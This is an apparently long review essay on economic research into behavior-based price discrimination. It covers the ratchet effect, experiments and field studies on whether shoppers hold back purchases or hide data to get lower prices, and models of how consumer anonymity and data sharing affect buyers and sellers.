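Economists studied the same problem in regulation before they applied it to shopping. If a regulator raises a firm's target after a good year, the firm learns to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Someone who reveals a high value or a low cost gets worse terms from then on, and so has a reason to hide it.

The effect grows with the length of the relationship, because a purchase that reveals a high value can raise the price on more future visits. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, describe earlier results by Hart and Tirole (1988) and Schmidt (1993) for a seller who meets the same buyer many times and cannot commit to future prices. In equilibrium, the seller charges the lowest value any buyer might have until the last few visits. With values of 10 and 4 and a hundred visits, the seller would earn about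 4 per visit instead of the 6 it could earn without tracking buyers, and buyers with a value of 10 would gain 6 on almost every visit.

A seller can recover part of the loss with a limited promise. Devanur and colleagues consider a seller whose only possible promise is not to raise the price after a purchase, as an internet provider does with a two-year contract. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this seller earns about 7 over a hundred rounds, compared with 25 under full commitment. Without any promise, its total revenue stays below a fixed amount however many rounds there are.

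These results assume that every buyer is strategic. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, add naive buyers whom the seller cannot tell apart from strategic ones. With two periods and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with a fixed price earns 0.5. A seller that tracks buyers and cannot commit earns 0.571 if all buyers are naive and 0.45 if all are strategic. By their formula, tracking earns more than the fixed price only if at least about 63% of buyers are naive.

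The seller's revenue falls from 0.45 to about 0.436 as the share of naive buyers rises from zero to 37%. This happens because a naive buyer who refuses a price does value the good at less, so a larger naive share makes a strategic buyer's refusal more believable. Above 37%, the seller switches to a high first price aimed at naive buyers, and its revenue starts to rise.

Long relationships are less clear-cut than older results suggest. Patel and colleagues model a relationship that continues indefinitely, with future money worth somewhat less than present money. In their model, even a tiny share of naive buyers rules out the equilibrium in which the seller never learns anything. In other equilibria, the seller learns a lot and earns a substantial fraction of what it would earn with commitment. Some of these equilibria exist even when every buyer is strategic. The theory therefore allows both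 outcomes, and choosing between them requires further assumptions about how people behave.

### When buyers don't know what they will want

So far, every buyer has known at her first visit what the good will be worth to her at the second. Mishra (2014) drops this assumption in *Consumer Privacy and Targeted Pricing with Stochastic Valuations*. Suppose the values are again 10 and 4, but each buyer has a 70% chance of having the same value at the second visit.

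A high-value buyer now has less to gain by refusing. If she refuses and gets an offer of 4 later, she gains 6 only if her value is still high, so refusing is worth at most 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. At a first price of 5.8 she gains 4.2 by buying, and she buys, while low-value buyers refuse. The seller can then use the purchase record to tell the two types apart completely, which is never possible when strategic buyers know their future values.

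If half of the buyers start with a high value, the seller's best first price is 5.8, which earns an average of 2.9 per buyer on the first visit. On the second visit, the seller charges past buyers 10 and everyone else 4. This earns 5.5, compared with 5 without a record, so the record adds 0.5 once it exists. But the seller's total is 8.4, less than the 10 it would have earned by charging everyone 10 on both visits without tracking. Buyers keep 3, whereas without tracking they would keep nothing.

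This only partly resolves Acquisti and Varian's puzzle. It explains why a firm would pay for existing purchase data, but not why it would want buyers to know that it collects such data.

If the share of high-value buyers rises from 50% to 60%, awareness hurts the buyers. The seller now charges 10 first, and 2/9 of the high-value buyers refuse. That is just enough to convince the seller not to offer a discount to anyone who refused, including the low-value buyers. It charges everyone 10 again, and consumer surplus is zero. If all the buyers had been naive, the seller would have offered 4 to those who refused. Some low-value buyers would have had a high value by then, and their gain would have averaged 0.72 over all buyers.

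*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) shows that the seller's loss also occurs when a buyer's value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, rather than at one of two levels, and can persist to any degree. Under fairly standard assumptions, a seller that cannot commit never earns more by responding to purchases than by posting all its prices in advance. When tastes change, the seller would ideally promise a lower price after a purchase, as a loyalty card does. But once the buyer has bought, the seller believes that her value is high and wants to raise the price instead.

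Both results reverse if a high value today makes a high value tomorrow less likely. In Mishra's model, buying then brings a discount on the next purchase, and people may pay more than an item is worth to them to get it. If a buyer's value stays the same only 25% of the time, a low-value buyer might pay up to 8.5 for something worth 4 to her, because she will probably value the next one at 10 and wants the seller to offer it at 4. Sellers in such a market profit from telling buyers about the tracking.

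### Buying less instead of not at all

In the examples above, a buyer takes one unit or none. Often she can send a weaker signal by buying less, and the seller who uses that signal may be one she has never dealt with. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) studies a buyer who meets one firm after another. Each firm sees a score that summarizes her past purchases and uses it to set its price.

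*Ratings-Based Price Discrimination*, an early draft by Bonatti and Cisternas (2017), models a buyer who deals with a series of monopolists, meeting each one once. Her willingness to pay drifts over time around an average that the firms know. An intermediary records how much she buys, with some error, and combines the records into a score in which purchases count for less as they age. If her current taste for the good is θ and she buys q units at price p, she gains (θ − p)q − q²/2. If she ignored the score, she would buy θ − p units.

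Suppose a buyer's θ is 10. A firm that expects her to buy 10 − p units charges 5 and sells her 5, and she gains 12.5. Now suppose she buys one unit less than she would like at every price, to keep her score down. A firm that expects this charges 4.5 and sells her 4.5 units. She buys half a unit less but pays less for each unit, and her gain rises to about 14.6. For a buyer whose θ is 2, the same habit raises the gain only from 0.5 to about 0.63, because the discount applies to very few units.

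Firms still use the score later to charge her more when she wants the good more. Bonatti and Cisternas find that for buyers whose average willingness to pay is high, the lower average price outweighs this loss, so tracking leaves them better off. Tracking only hurts naive buyers, who don't cut back, and it hurts them more as the data improve.

Buying less also makes purchases less informative, which hurts firms. They do better with a score that gives old purchases more weight than accurate prediction would require. A large purchase then raises a buyer's prices for longer, but an outdated score is a weaker guide to what she wants now, so prices respond to it less strongly at first and she has less reason to hold back. Firms have to commit to using such a score, because at any moment a more accurate one would earn them more.

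If the buyer cannot see her score, her demand is less sensitive to price and firms charge more. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), which Bonatti and Cisternas wrote for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, explains why. A buyer who knows her score can tell when a price is too high for that score and refuse it. If she doesn't know it, she takes a high price as a sign that her score is high. She then expects to face high prices for some time and to buy little, so a future discount would be worth less to her and she has less reason to cut back now.

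A buyer who suspects tracking but cannot see her score can end up worse off than a naive buyer, because she still buys less to protect her score but no longer gets the lower average price in return. Most buyers who suspect tracking are in this position, since firms rarely disclose such scores. The model leaves out benefits from data, such as better recommendations, and rivals who might undercut a high price. Either could make tracking better for buyers than these results imply.

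## Do people hold back purchases to get a lower price?

Buyers withhold when they refuse a purchase because they expect their refusal to lower the price they are offered later. Many shoppers also wait for sales, but someone who puts off buying a coat until January expects the shop to cut the price for everybody, whatever she does in December. The two look alike in a shop's records, where a customer looks at something, leaves and later buys it for less. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare people whose refusal can lower a later price with similar people whose refusal cannot.

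### The gift-card experiment

Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, made this comparison in an online experiment after publicly registering the hypotheses. The participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, a participant received $10 and could spend part of it on a $10 Walmart gift card. The first price was $7 for everyone. After each round, an algorithm raised the price by $1 if the participant had bought the card and cut it by $1 if they had refused. Participants knew that an algorithm set the prices and that prices might differ between rounds and between people, but they had to work out the rule themselves.

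At the end, one participant in ten received the outcome of one of their rounds, chosen at random, as a bonus. Nobody could receive two gift cards, so buying in one round gave participants no reason to want the card less in the next.

Suppose a participant would pay up to $7.50 for the card and plays four rounds. If she buys whenever the price is below $7.50, she buys at $7, refuses at $8, buys at $7 and refuses at $8, for a total gain of $1. If she refuses the first two offers, she can then buy at $5 and $6, for a total gain of $4. Because only one round counted and only one person in ten was paid, refusing the first two offers was worth an average of only 7.5 cents more to her.

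Participants learned that a round was their last only when it began. Some therefore started the second round knowing it was their last, while others expected to continue. Everyone had the same information until then, and the only new difference between the two groups was whether refusing to buy could still lower a later price.

Porat randomly assigned people to seven groups. Four groups played one, two, three and four rounds respectively, with no further information. The other three played four rounds and read a warning, in bold, that buying or not buying might raise or lower later prices. Two of these groups could also hide a decision from the algorithm. Of 1,880 recruits, 1,592 gave valid and complete responses. Porat excluded 385 of those for failing a test on the instructions, which left 1,207 people, with 170 to 176 in each group.

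The table gives the share of each group that bought the card. The last figure in each row comes from a round that participants knew was their last.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 34% | | | |
| Two rounds | 32% | 45% | | |
| Three rounds | 34% | 31% | 52% | |
| Four rounds | 27% | 27% | 45% | 43% |
| Four rounds, warned | 32% | 25% | 41% | 50% |
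| Warned, could block data before deciding | 25% | 25% | 37% | 53% |
| Warned, could delete data after deciding | 26% | 26% | 49% | 51% |

Porat found no sign of withholding in the first round, when nobody had yet seen a price change. In the second round, 45% of people who knew it was their last round bought the card, compared with 31% and 27% in the two groups that had not been told and expected to continue. Together, those two groups were more than a third less likely to buy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The effect came mainly from people who had refused in the first round and had just seen the price fall to $6.

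The gap in the third round, 52% against 45%, could be chance. By then, few people had much to gain from refusing. With one round left, a person who refuses gives up the surplus from this round and gets a final price $2 lower than if they had bought, so they gain only if this round's surplus is less than $2. By Porat's count, only 60 of the 172 people in the four-round group were in that position.

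The second-round gap may also arise because hearing that a round is the last prompts people to buy, particularly if they think of the game as a search for one cheap gift card. They would wait for a good price even if they believed that prices moved at random. The results from the unwarned groups can't rule this out. The groups that could hide their decisions provide better evidence. They hid purchases more often than refusals, which makes sense only if they believed that buying would raise the price.

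### Worthwhile purchases that people gave up

To tell whether people refused a card they valued above its price, Porat needed to know each person's willingness to pay, because a drop in purchases alone does not show this. After the rounds, participants stated the most they would pay for the card, and a computer then drew a price between $0 and $10. They bought at the drawn price if it was no higher than the amount they had stated. The stated amount affected whether they bought but not the price they paid, so they had no reason to lie. The average stated amount was $5.10, well below the opening price of $7, so strategy is not needed to explain many of the refusals in the table.

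People also made mistakes, or were unsure what the card was worth to them. In the second round, 24.1% of the unwarned participants who knew they were finishing refused a price at or below the value they later stated, although they had nothing to gain by refusing. Among participants who had read the warning and expected to continue, 55% refused such a price. In the third round, the figures were 16.3% and 42.4%. The difference between the two groups, 31 percentage points in the second round and 26 in the third, is the best estimate of how many worthwhile purchases people gave up to influence the price. Unwarned participants who expected to continue also refused such prices more often than those who were finishing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third round.

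Porat concludes that disclosure clearly increases withholding. The warned group bought 20.5 percentage points less often than the finishing group in the second round and 11.1 points less often in the third. Both gaps are larger than those without a warning. But the finishing group had neither a warning nor further rounds, so people who expected more rounds and had no warning are a better comparison. They bought 31% and 27% of the time in the second round, against 25% for the warned group. Chance could easily produce such a difference in groups of this size. The experiment is stronger evidence that people withhold after seeing a price respond than that a warning makes many more people withhold.

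The warning was also far more effective than real disclosures are likely to be. It was one sentence long, the median participant spent 24 seconds on it, and 96% then correctly answered a question about it.

### Using the right to hide a decision

From the second round on, two of the warned groups could stop the algorithm from using a decision, which kept the next price the same. One group chose whether to do this before deciding whether to buy, as with a cookie banner, and the other chose afterwards, as with a request to delete data. Both knew the current price when they chose. To get low prices, a participant should hide every purchase and let the algorithm use every refusal.

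Participants hid only some of their purchases from the algorithm. They let it use their decisions 79.5% of the time. About 40% of the decisions in those rounds were purchases, so even if participants revealed every refusal, they must also have revealed nearly half of their purchases. Revealing a purchase raised the next price, except in the last round, when it made no difference.

Still, people held back purchases more often than refusals to buy. Comparing each person's decisions across the second and third rounds, Porat found that people were 14 percentage points less likely to let the algorithm use a purchase. The gap was 20 points for those who chose whether to share their decision after making it. For those who chose beforehand, it was 7 points, which could be chance. Porat suspects that people use the right to withhold data more carefully when they already know what they have to hide,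 but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak.

The right to hide a decision did not noticeably reduce withholding. In the second round, 25% and 26% of people in the groups that had it bought the card, about the same as in the group that had only the warning. People who hid their decision bought more often than those who revealed it, but they may have hidden it because they were buying. Hiding a purchase only keeps the price the same, while revealing a refusal still lowers it. The participant who would pay $7.50 now does best by refusing twice, then buying at $5 in both remaining rounds and hiding the first purchase. She gains $5 instead of $4, but withholds just as often as before.

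In an October 2025 seminar abstract, Porat (2025) adds that participants held back less than a rational choice model predicts. The experiment has circulated as a working paper since 2024, and the theory behind it appeared in the Journal of Legal Studies as *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms* (Porat, 2026).

Omri Ben-Shahar, who reviewed both papers for the online law journal Jotwell in 2025, asks whether people would also hold back purchases from Uber, Amazon and United Airlines. Porat gives several reasons for doubt. Shoppers rarely see how their behavior changes a price, because prices also move with the market. Months may pass between purchases, and a seller may base prices on browsing as well as buying. The experiment also made withholding unusually safe, because its algorithm always lowered the price after a refusal. A seller who expects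 withholding may not do that.

### Searching less to hide a preference

Buyers can also hold back information about what they want. If someone looking for a hotel filters for a beach, a pool and a gym, the results will suit her better, but the seller can infer, just before showing her a price, that she will value them more.

Hillenbrand and Hippel (2017), in *Strategic Inattention in Product Search*, tested whether people use fewer filters to get a lower price. Their experiment in Bonn had 192 participants, half buyers and half sellers. Each seller had 32 products, one for every combination of five yes-or-no features. A computer chose one product as the buyer's ideal, and any product was worth €1 to her for each feature it shared with that ideal. The buyer then chose how many filters to use, from zero to five, and only products that matched her ideal on at least that many features stayed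 on the list.

The seller did not know the buyer's ideal product but set a price for each number of filters the buyer might use. The computer then drew one of the remaining products at random, and the buyer chose whether to buy it at the seller's price.

We can calculate the theoretical outcome by counting the products that remain after filtering. With two filters, 26 products remain, each worth at least €2 to the buyer, so the seller is certain to earn €2 by charging €2. Charging €3 would earn only €1.85 on average, because 10 of the 26 products are worth just €2. The table repeats this calculation for each number of filters, assuming that a buyer accepts a price equal to her value.

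| Filters | Seller's best price | Seller's average revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €2 | €1.63 | €0.72 |
| 1 | €2 | €1.68 | €0.74 |
| 2 | €2 | €2.00 | €0.88 |
| 3 | €3 | €3.00 | €0.44 |
| 4 | €4 | €4.00 | €0.17 |
| 5 | €5 | €5.00 | €0 |

The buyer does best with two filters. If she used all five, she would get her ideal product and total surplus would be €5, but the seller would take all of it. With two filters, total surplus is only €2.88, of which she keeps €0.88.

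In Hillenbrand and Hippel's 15-period experiment, since published in *Management Science*, sellers charged more when buyers used more filters. Buyers limited their filtering, though less than the theory predicts. As the experiment went on, sellers profited from the additional filtering and buyers did not. Some pairs stayed together for all 15 periods, which gave the seller a reason to avoid exploiting a buyer who might filter less next time. Staying together made little difference, although total gains were slightly higher than when partners changed every period.

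These buyers' behavior was closer to masking than to withholding, since they were trying to keep down the price of their current purchase rather than a later one. Like Porat's participants, they changed their behavior in the right direction but not by enough.

### Discounts for items left in the cart

The largest field experiment on how shoppers react to targeted discounts took place at Alibaba, the Chinese online retail company, and covered more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. Between March 12 and April 11, 2016, Alibaba looked for customers who had left a product in their shopping cart for more than 24 hours. It offered a randomly chosen group of them a discount on that product and offered the others no discount. Zhang, Dai and colleagues analyzed the results in *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* (2020). Five of the eight researchers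 worked for Alibaba.

Customers who understood the rule could get discounts by filling a cart and waiting a day. The researchers followed both groups for a month after the promotion to see whether the discounts had changed how people shopped.

The discounts doubled sales of the promoted products on the day of the offer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports a sample of one million users and a median discount of 13%. The discount made customers 116% more likely to buy, and the increase was 173% among the two-thirds who saw the offer.

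The changes over the following month were tiny by comparison. Customers who had received a discount viewed 0.53% more products, and the share of viewed products that they added to their carts rose by 0.41%. They paid 0.02% less for the same items than customers who had received no discount, about two cents on a $100 purchase.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers may have added more products to their carts in the hope of further discounts, and may have paid less because they searched for lower prices. Both explanations are plausible, but there are others. The discount may have been a pleasant surprise that made people more interested in the platform, and people who look at more products will sometimes find a cheaper seller. Customers in the discount group also bought more often during that month, whereas people who were holding back purchases would tend to buy less often or later.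 In Greenbaum's *Olin study* (2019), a university news article about the research, Zhang says that customers were also keeping things in their carts for longer. That is closer to holding back purchases, but the article gives no figure for it.

A few people could have become very good at this even though the average saving was only 0.02%. The average would be the same if one customer in a hundred learned to save 2% and the others learned nothing. But it is too small for a discount for hesitating to have quickly turned most shoppers into skilled bargainers. The sample was so large that the researchers could detect an effect far too small for any shopper to notice, so statistical significance doesn't show that the effect is important.

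Porat's participants started withholding purchases after only one price change. The conditions at Alibaba may explain much of the contrast with its customers. In the gift-card experiment, the price changed immediately after each decision, and participants had little else to pay attention to. Alibaba customers got a coupon a day or more after putting something in a cart, with no explanation, while other prices on the platform were changing too.

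Customers also viewed more products and added them to their carts more readily when shopping with sellers who had never offered them a discount. One seller's promotion can therefore change how people shop with other sellers. The effects are too small to matter much to any one of those sellers, but they add up for the platform. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Alibaba became more cautious about targeted promotions and decided not to expand this one aggressively. According to Greenbaum, the company ended it altogether.

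### A different coupon every day

A US home decor retailer sends its customers an email every day with a coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off the entire order. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, built an algorithm that chooses the coupon for each customer. It estimates q(x, v), the chance that a customer with profile x will buy when offered a discount v, and picks the discount that maximizes

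(1 − λv) × q(x, v).

When λ is 1, this maximizes expected revenue. On days when the discounts would exceed its budget, the retailer raises λ so that the algorithm discounts less.

In May and June 2024, the retailer tested the algorithm on more than 20 million customers, half of whom still got coupons from the old system. Over the 11 days for which the retailer shared results, the new algorithm brought in 4.5% more revenue than the old system. It sent only 11.56% more of the 12% coupons, but revenue from those coupons tripled, so it evidently sent them to people who would have bought anyway.

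Customers can gain by looking reluctant to buy. On a $100 order, a customer who seems to need persuading might get $20 off, while one who seems certain to buy gets $12 off. The algorithm predicts that a better coupon will make more difference to people who click on the emails, visit their carts and have mostly bought with coupons in the past, but less difference if they have received a large coupon in the past week. A patient bargain hunter could qualify for the larger discount without trying to deceive anyone.

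The second part of the study looked at how past coupons affect present purchases. 150,000 customers each received a randomly chosen coupon of 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% every day for 11 days. Baek and colleagues compared customers whose best recent coupon was 12% or 15% with customers who had recently received 17% or 20%. The table shows how much more often the first group bought, by the number of past days the comparison covers.

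| Today's coupon | Past 3 days | Past 4 days | Past 5 days | Past 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% or 15% | +7.1% | +30.1% | +70.3% | +137.1% |
| 17% or 20% | −1.1% | +16.5% | +55.9% | +12.6% |

Nearly all the differences have the expected sign, but the large ones are based on very few purchases. Half of the random coupons were small, so only one customer in 128 would receive seven small coupons in a row. If the comparison uses only the 11 random days, the seven-day column has about 4,700 daily observations, split between its two figures. Customers bought on fewer than one day in a thousand, so each figure would be based on only a handful of purchases. The three-day column has about 30 times as many observations and shows almost no effect. The direction is believable, but 137% is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

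Baek and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reference effect, in which customers remember the best recent offer and are disappointed by today's coupon. The few people who were about to buy may also have used a good coupon when it came, leaving fewer likely buyers a few days later. Neither explanation involves holding back a purchase to get a lower price. The coupons were random, so refusing one could not improve the next, and the test could not have detected people who refuse coupons to get better ones.

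The researchers then worked out the best long-run sequence of coupons for a customer who remembers the best offer from a fixed number of past days. They proved that the seller can always do best with a repeating cycle. After reducing the discount, the seller repeats the smaller one until the customer has forgotten the larger one, but after increasing it, the seller offers the larger one only once. With a memory of three days, a cycle might consist of three days at 15%, three days at 12% and one day at 20%.

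Customers in this model look only at the past. A real customer who noticed the cycle could delay her shopping until the seventh day, but that would be waiting for a sale, because the 20% coupon would arrive whether or not she had used the others.

### Leaving a cart on purpose

Shoppers who abandon a full cart to get a coupon are holding back a purchase, because they expect leaving to trigger the discount. They give up less than Porat's participants, who lost the surplus from a whole round when they refused to buy. A shopper who leaves a shirt in a cart may only have to wait until the evening.

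Retailers can see that a shopper left but not why, so evidence on intentions comes from surveys, and the recent ones come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CouponFollow, a coupon website, surveyed 1,000 US adults for *What's Really Stopping Americans From Clicking Buy* and found that 51% had deliberately abandoned an online cart in the hope of a discount email. That figure would include anyone who had done so even once, years ago. In January 2026, a survey of 1,072 US consumers for Omnisend, which sells email marketing software, found that 60% abandoned carts often or occasionally, expecting a discount or a reminder. The 60% combines people who want a discount with people who want a reminder, who are not bargaining.

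The figures for waiting in general are higher, but they are weaker evidence of withholding because they include people who wait for Black Friday. In CouponFollow's survey, 91% said that they delayed purchases to wait for a discount. CouponFollow's *Why Discounts Matter More Than Brand Loyalty in 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,009 adults surveyed in March 2026 said they did this, but only 23% did it regularly. ConsumerAffairs' *The online shopping tricks making Americans hit 'wait' instead of 'buy'*, an article about the first survey, also mixes general waiting with withholding, putting advice on end-of-season sales next to advice on abandoning carts.

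The surveys show that people are familiar with the idea of deliberately abandoning a purchase to get a lower price. Focus groups did not find the same familiarity with personalized pricing. People can learn the abandonment tactic from a friend or a news article without knowing anything about how a seller estimates willingness to pay.

Holding back a purchase also seems to work at some retailers. Decodo, a web data company, tracked more than 1,500 products at 120 retailers during 2025. *Those bots sending discounts to your email is dynamic pricing in action* (Gioino, 2026) reports that fast-fashion shops usually sent the first discount within four to twelve hours, and beauty brands within about a day. Furniture and mattress companies that sell directly to consumers increased their discounts gradually, and the best one often came in the third or fourth email, a week or two later. Travel companies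 sometimes responded within 15 minutes. Luxury retailers almost never offered a discount.

A shop may email the same 10% code to everyone who abandons a cart, without estimating what each shopper would pay. A shopper who knows this can still pay less by waiting for the code than by buying immediately.

Shoppers who wait for a coupon may lose more than it saves them. In the survey that ConsumerAffairs describes, 60% of shoppers had seen an item sell out while they waited, and 54% had forgotten about a purchase. CouponFollow's *Abandoned at Checkout*, based on a separate survey of 1,016 Americans, reports that nearly nine in ten of those who held off for a coupon or a lower price came back to find the item sold out or more expensive. That figure seems to count anyone who has ever had this happen, so it does not give the odds for any one purchase.

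Leaving without buying can also fail to bring a discount if the shopper comes back too often. According to Gioino, retailers interpret repeated searches for the same product as urgency, which can delay or prevent the discount.

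## Does hiding from the seller make buyers better off?

Hiding a purchase can save one buyer money but leave buyers as a group worse off, because the price for unrecognized customers depends on how many others are hiding. In the tracked two-visit market, where 60% of buyers value the good at 10 and 40% at 4, the seller charged 4 on the first visit and 10 on the second, because many high-value buyers would have refused a higher first price. On average, the seller earned 10 per buyer and each buyer gained a surplus of 3.6.

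Now suppose every buyer can erase the record of her first purchase for free. A high-value buyer can buy, erase the record and look the same as someone who refused. Refusing therefore gains her nothing, so she accepts any first price up to 10. On the second visit all buyers look new, 60% of them are high-value, and the seller charges 10 again. Its profit rises from 10 to 12, and the buyers' gain falls from 3.6 to zero.

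One buyer among thousands can't prevent this by leaving her record in place, because her choice doesn't change the seller's prices. All the buyers would do better if none of them could hide.

In this example, high-value buyers are indifferent about hiding because the seller charges 10 to both recognized and unrecognized customers. At least 4/9 of them must still hide, just as at least 4/9 had to refuse a first price of 10 when nobody could hide. The loss also depends on the mix of buyers. With 30% high-value buyers, the seller charges 4 both times, with or without anonymity, and with 80%, buyers have no surplus to lose.

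### When hiding has a cost

Hiding becomes strictly attractive when the amount buyers are willing to pay can fall anywhere in a range. *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, models this case with a monopolist that sells to the same people twice and cannot commit to its later prices. After buying, a customer can erase the record, which may take time or money, for example to block cookies or set up a temporary email address. The seller then sets one price for the customers it recognizes and another for everyone else.

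Suppose buyers' values for a good are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the good costs nothing to supply, and both visits count equally. If nobody can hide, the seller charges everyone 3 on the first visit. On the second, it charges recognized customers 6 and everyone else 3, so a lone customer who could hide for free would pay 3 instead of 6 on the second visit. If hiding is free for everyone, all customers hide and the price is 5 on both visits. The table's figures come from applying Conitzer and colleagues' formulas to this example. Profit and consumer surplus are averages per buyer over both visits, and consumer surplus is net of the cost of hiding.

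| Cost of hiding | First-visit customers who hide | First price | Later price if unrecognized | Later price if recognized | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 or more | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.00 | 68% | 4.25 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 2.78 |
| 2.22 | 25% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.21 |
| 2.86 | none | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 4.49 | 3.47 |
| 3.00 or more | none | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 | 3.25 |

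A higher cost of hiding helps buyers at first. They know that they will later have to either hide, at that cost, or pay the higher price for recognized customers. This makes them reluctant to buy on the first visit, so the seller has to cut its first price to win them over. Fewer regular customers then pose as new ones, which makes it worthwhile for the seller to offer unrecognized customers a lower price too.

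Buyers do best when hiding costs 2.86. Nobody hides at that cost, but the option to hide still protects buyers, because customers would start hiding if the gap between the seller's two later prices exceeded 2.86. Once hiding costs more than that, the seller can widen the gap, and all its prices rise until the cost of hiding reaches 3.

The seller prefers free anonymity because it earns an average of 5 per buyer, compared with 4.5 when hiding is impossible. When buyers can't hide, 40% buy twice and pay 3 + 6 = 9, and another 30% buy once and pay 3. The seller would collect the same amount by offering everyone one unit at 6, which 40% would buy, and another at 3, which 70% would buy. Those units earn 2.4 and 2.1 per buyer. The best price for a single unit is 5, which earns 2.5, so the seller would earn more by selling both units at 5. A seller that could commit to its prices would charge 5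 on both visits, and free anonymity has the same effect as that commitment.

The result depends on buyers choosing whether to hide before they see the later prices. Conitzer and colleagues note that if the seller set those prices first and hiding cost anything, nobody would hide. They leave out any value people place on privacy itself and the harm leaked data can do outside the shop.

A cost of 2.86 would suit buyers, but whoever controls the cost may prefer a different one. Suppose a company sells anonymity for a fee of 1. The fee brings in about 0.32 per buyer and reduces the seller's profit by 0.39, so the seller could pay the company more than it would lose in fees to offer the service for free. Conitzer and colleagues report, as a preliminary finding, that such a company would make this deal. *Hide and Seek*, the 2012 published version of their paper, concludes that buyers often lose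 when the monopolist or an independent third party controls the cost.

Sellers stop favoring anonymity, and have reason to obstruct it, if they learn enough from a purchase. *Profit Effects of Consumers' Identity Management* (Laussel, Long and Resende, 2021) models a monopolist with repeat customers. Its profit is generally highest when hiding is free if it knows only the date of each customer's first purchase, but highest when hiding is too expensive for anyone if it learns each customer's exact willingness to pay. In both cases, cheaper hiding leaves more low-value buyers unserved, because the seller gains less from cutting its introductory price to attract customers it won't be able to recognize later.

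### Too much hiding or too little

*Surfing Incognito* (Lagerlöf 2018) examines whether buyers hide more or less than would maximize total surplus. In the model, each buyer chooses the probability that her first purchase stays hidden, and a higher probability costs more. She chooses before she knows what the good is worth to her, much as people pick a browser setting once and keep it.

Total surplus is highest with some, but not complete, hiding. When hiding is impossible in the example above, people with values between 3 and 6 refuse a first price of 3, even though the good costs nothing to supply and each of those sales would add to total surplus. Some of them would buy if they had a chance of staying hidden. But if everyone stayed hidden, the seller could no longer tell who had refused and offer them a lower price.

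Buyers' incentives can lead them to hide too little or too much. Suppose the chance of hiding persuades someone who values a product at 5 to buy it at 3. She gains 2 and the seller gains 3, so total surplus rises by 5. She has too little reason to hide because she doesn't count the seller's gain. Now suppose that hiding lets a regular customer pay 3 instead of 6 for a later purchase. She gains 3 and the seller loses 3, so she has too much reason to hide, since total surplus doesn't change.

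The extra sales happen on the first visit and the savings on the second, so whether buyers hide too much or too little depends on how much the second visit counts relative to the first. Lagerlöf proves that they hide too much if both visits count equally. In numerical examples where the second visit counts for little, they hide too little. Excessive hiding should therefore be a bigger problem for groceries, which people soon buy again, than for mattresses.

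Lagerlöf judges hiding by total surplus, while Conitzer and colleagues judge it by how well buyers do. The 3 that a regular customer saves by hiding does not count toward total surplus, because the seller loses the same amount. Hiding that is excessive by Lagerlöf's standard can therefore still leave buyers with more money. In the example of values from 0 to 10, however, free hiding is a mistake by both standards. Total surplus is 7.50 when hiding is free and 7.96 when it costs 2.86.

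### When sharing data harms other buyers

Sellers also get data from outside sources, such as apps and news sites. In *Personalization and Privacy Choice*, Rhodes and Zhou (2025) study buyers who decide once whether to share this data, before they know what they will want to buy. Sellers post a list price that anyone can pay and offer personal discounts to buyers who share their data.

A firm can't charge a buyer who shares her data more than the list price, because she can always pay that instead. Raising the list price loses sales to anonymous buyers but lets the firm collect more from those it knows. The more people share, the less the firm loses by raising it. For a monopolist with no production costs and values spread evenly between 0 and 10, Rhodes and Zhou's formula gives a list price of

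10 / (2 − s),

where s is the proportion of buyers who share their data. The price is 5 if nobody shares, 6.67 if half do, and 10 if everyone does. Average consumer surplus falls from 1.25 to 0.56 and then to zero.

Sharing doesn't change what any one buyer gains from a purchase from this monopolist. If she values the good above the list price, she pays the list price whether or not she shares. If she values it less, she either doesn't buy or pays a discounted price equal to her valuation, so she gains nothing. She will therefore share if she gets even a slightly better app in return. If everyone reasons this way, buyers give up an average of 1.25 each for that small improvement.

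Competition makes sharing more tempting, because rivals offer discounts to buyers who are nearly indifferent between their products. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's examples with two firms, 91% of buyers share, but consumer surplus would be highest, about 9% above its actual level, if only 47% did. In another example, with high production costs, a rise from five firms to six leads everyone to share. The list price jumps, and buyers are worse off than with five firms. Better data security can also hurt buyers by making them more willing to share.

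These findings seem to contradict Conitzer and colleagues, in whose model the people who hide harm the others. In that model, a regular customer who poses as a new one raises the price for new customers. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, a buyer who lets firms see her browsing history raises the list price. Paying anonymously at a shop resembles the first model, and refusing to be tracked across websites resembles the second. Rhodes and Zhou also find that when sharing harms others, too few people hide, but as long as some do, a free right to hide leaves every buyer better off than if firms had everyone's data.

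### What silence tells a monopolist

Refusing to share data reveals nothing about a buyer's willingness to pay if she decides before she knows what she wants, but if she already knows what she would pay, the seller may conclude that she has something to hide. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) models a buyer who can either prove her willingness to pay to a monopolist or stay silent. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 10 and nobody could prove anything, the seller would charge 5. It would earn 2.5 per buyer on average, and buyers would have an average surplus of 1.25.

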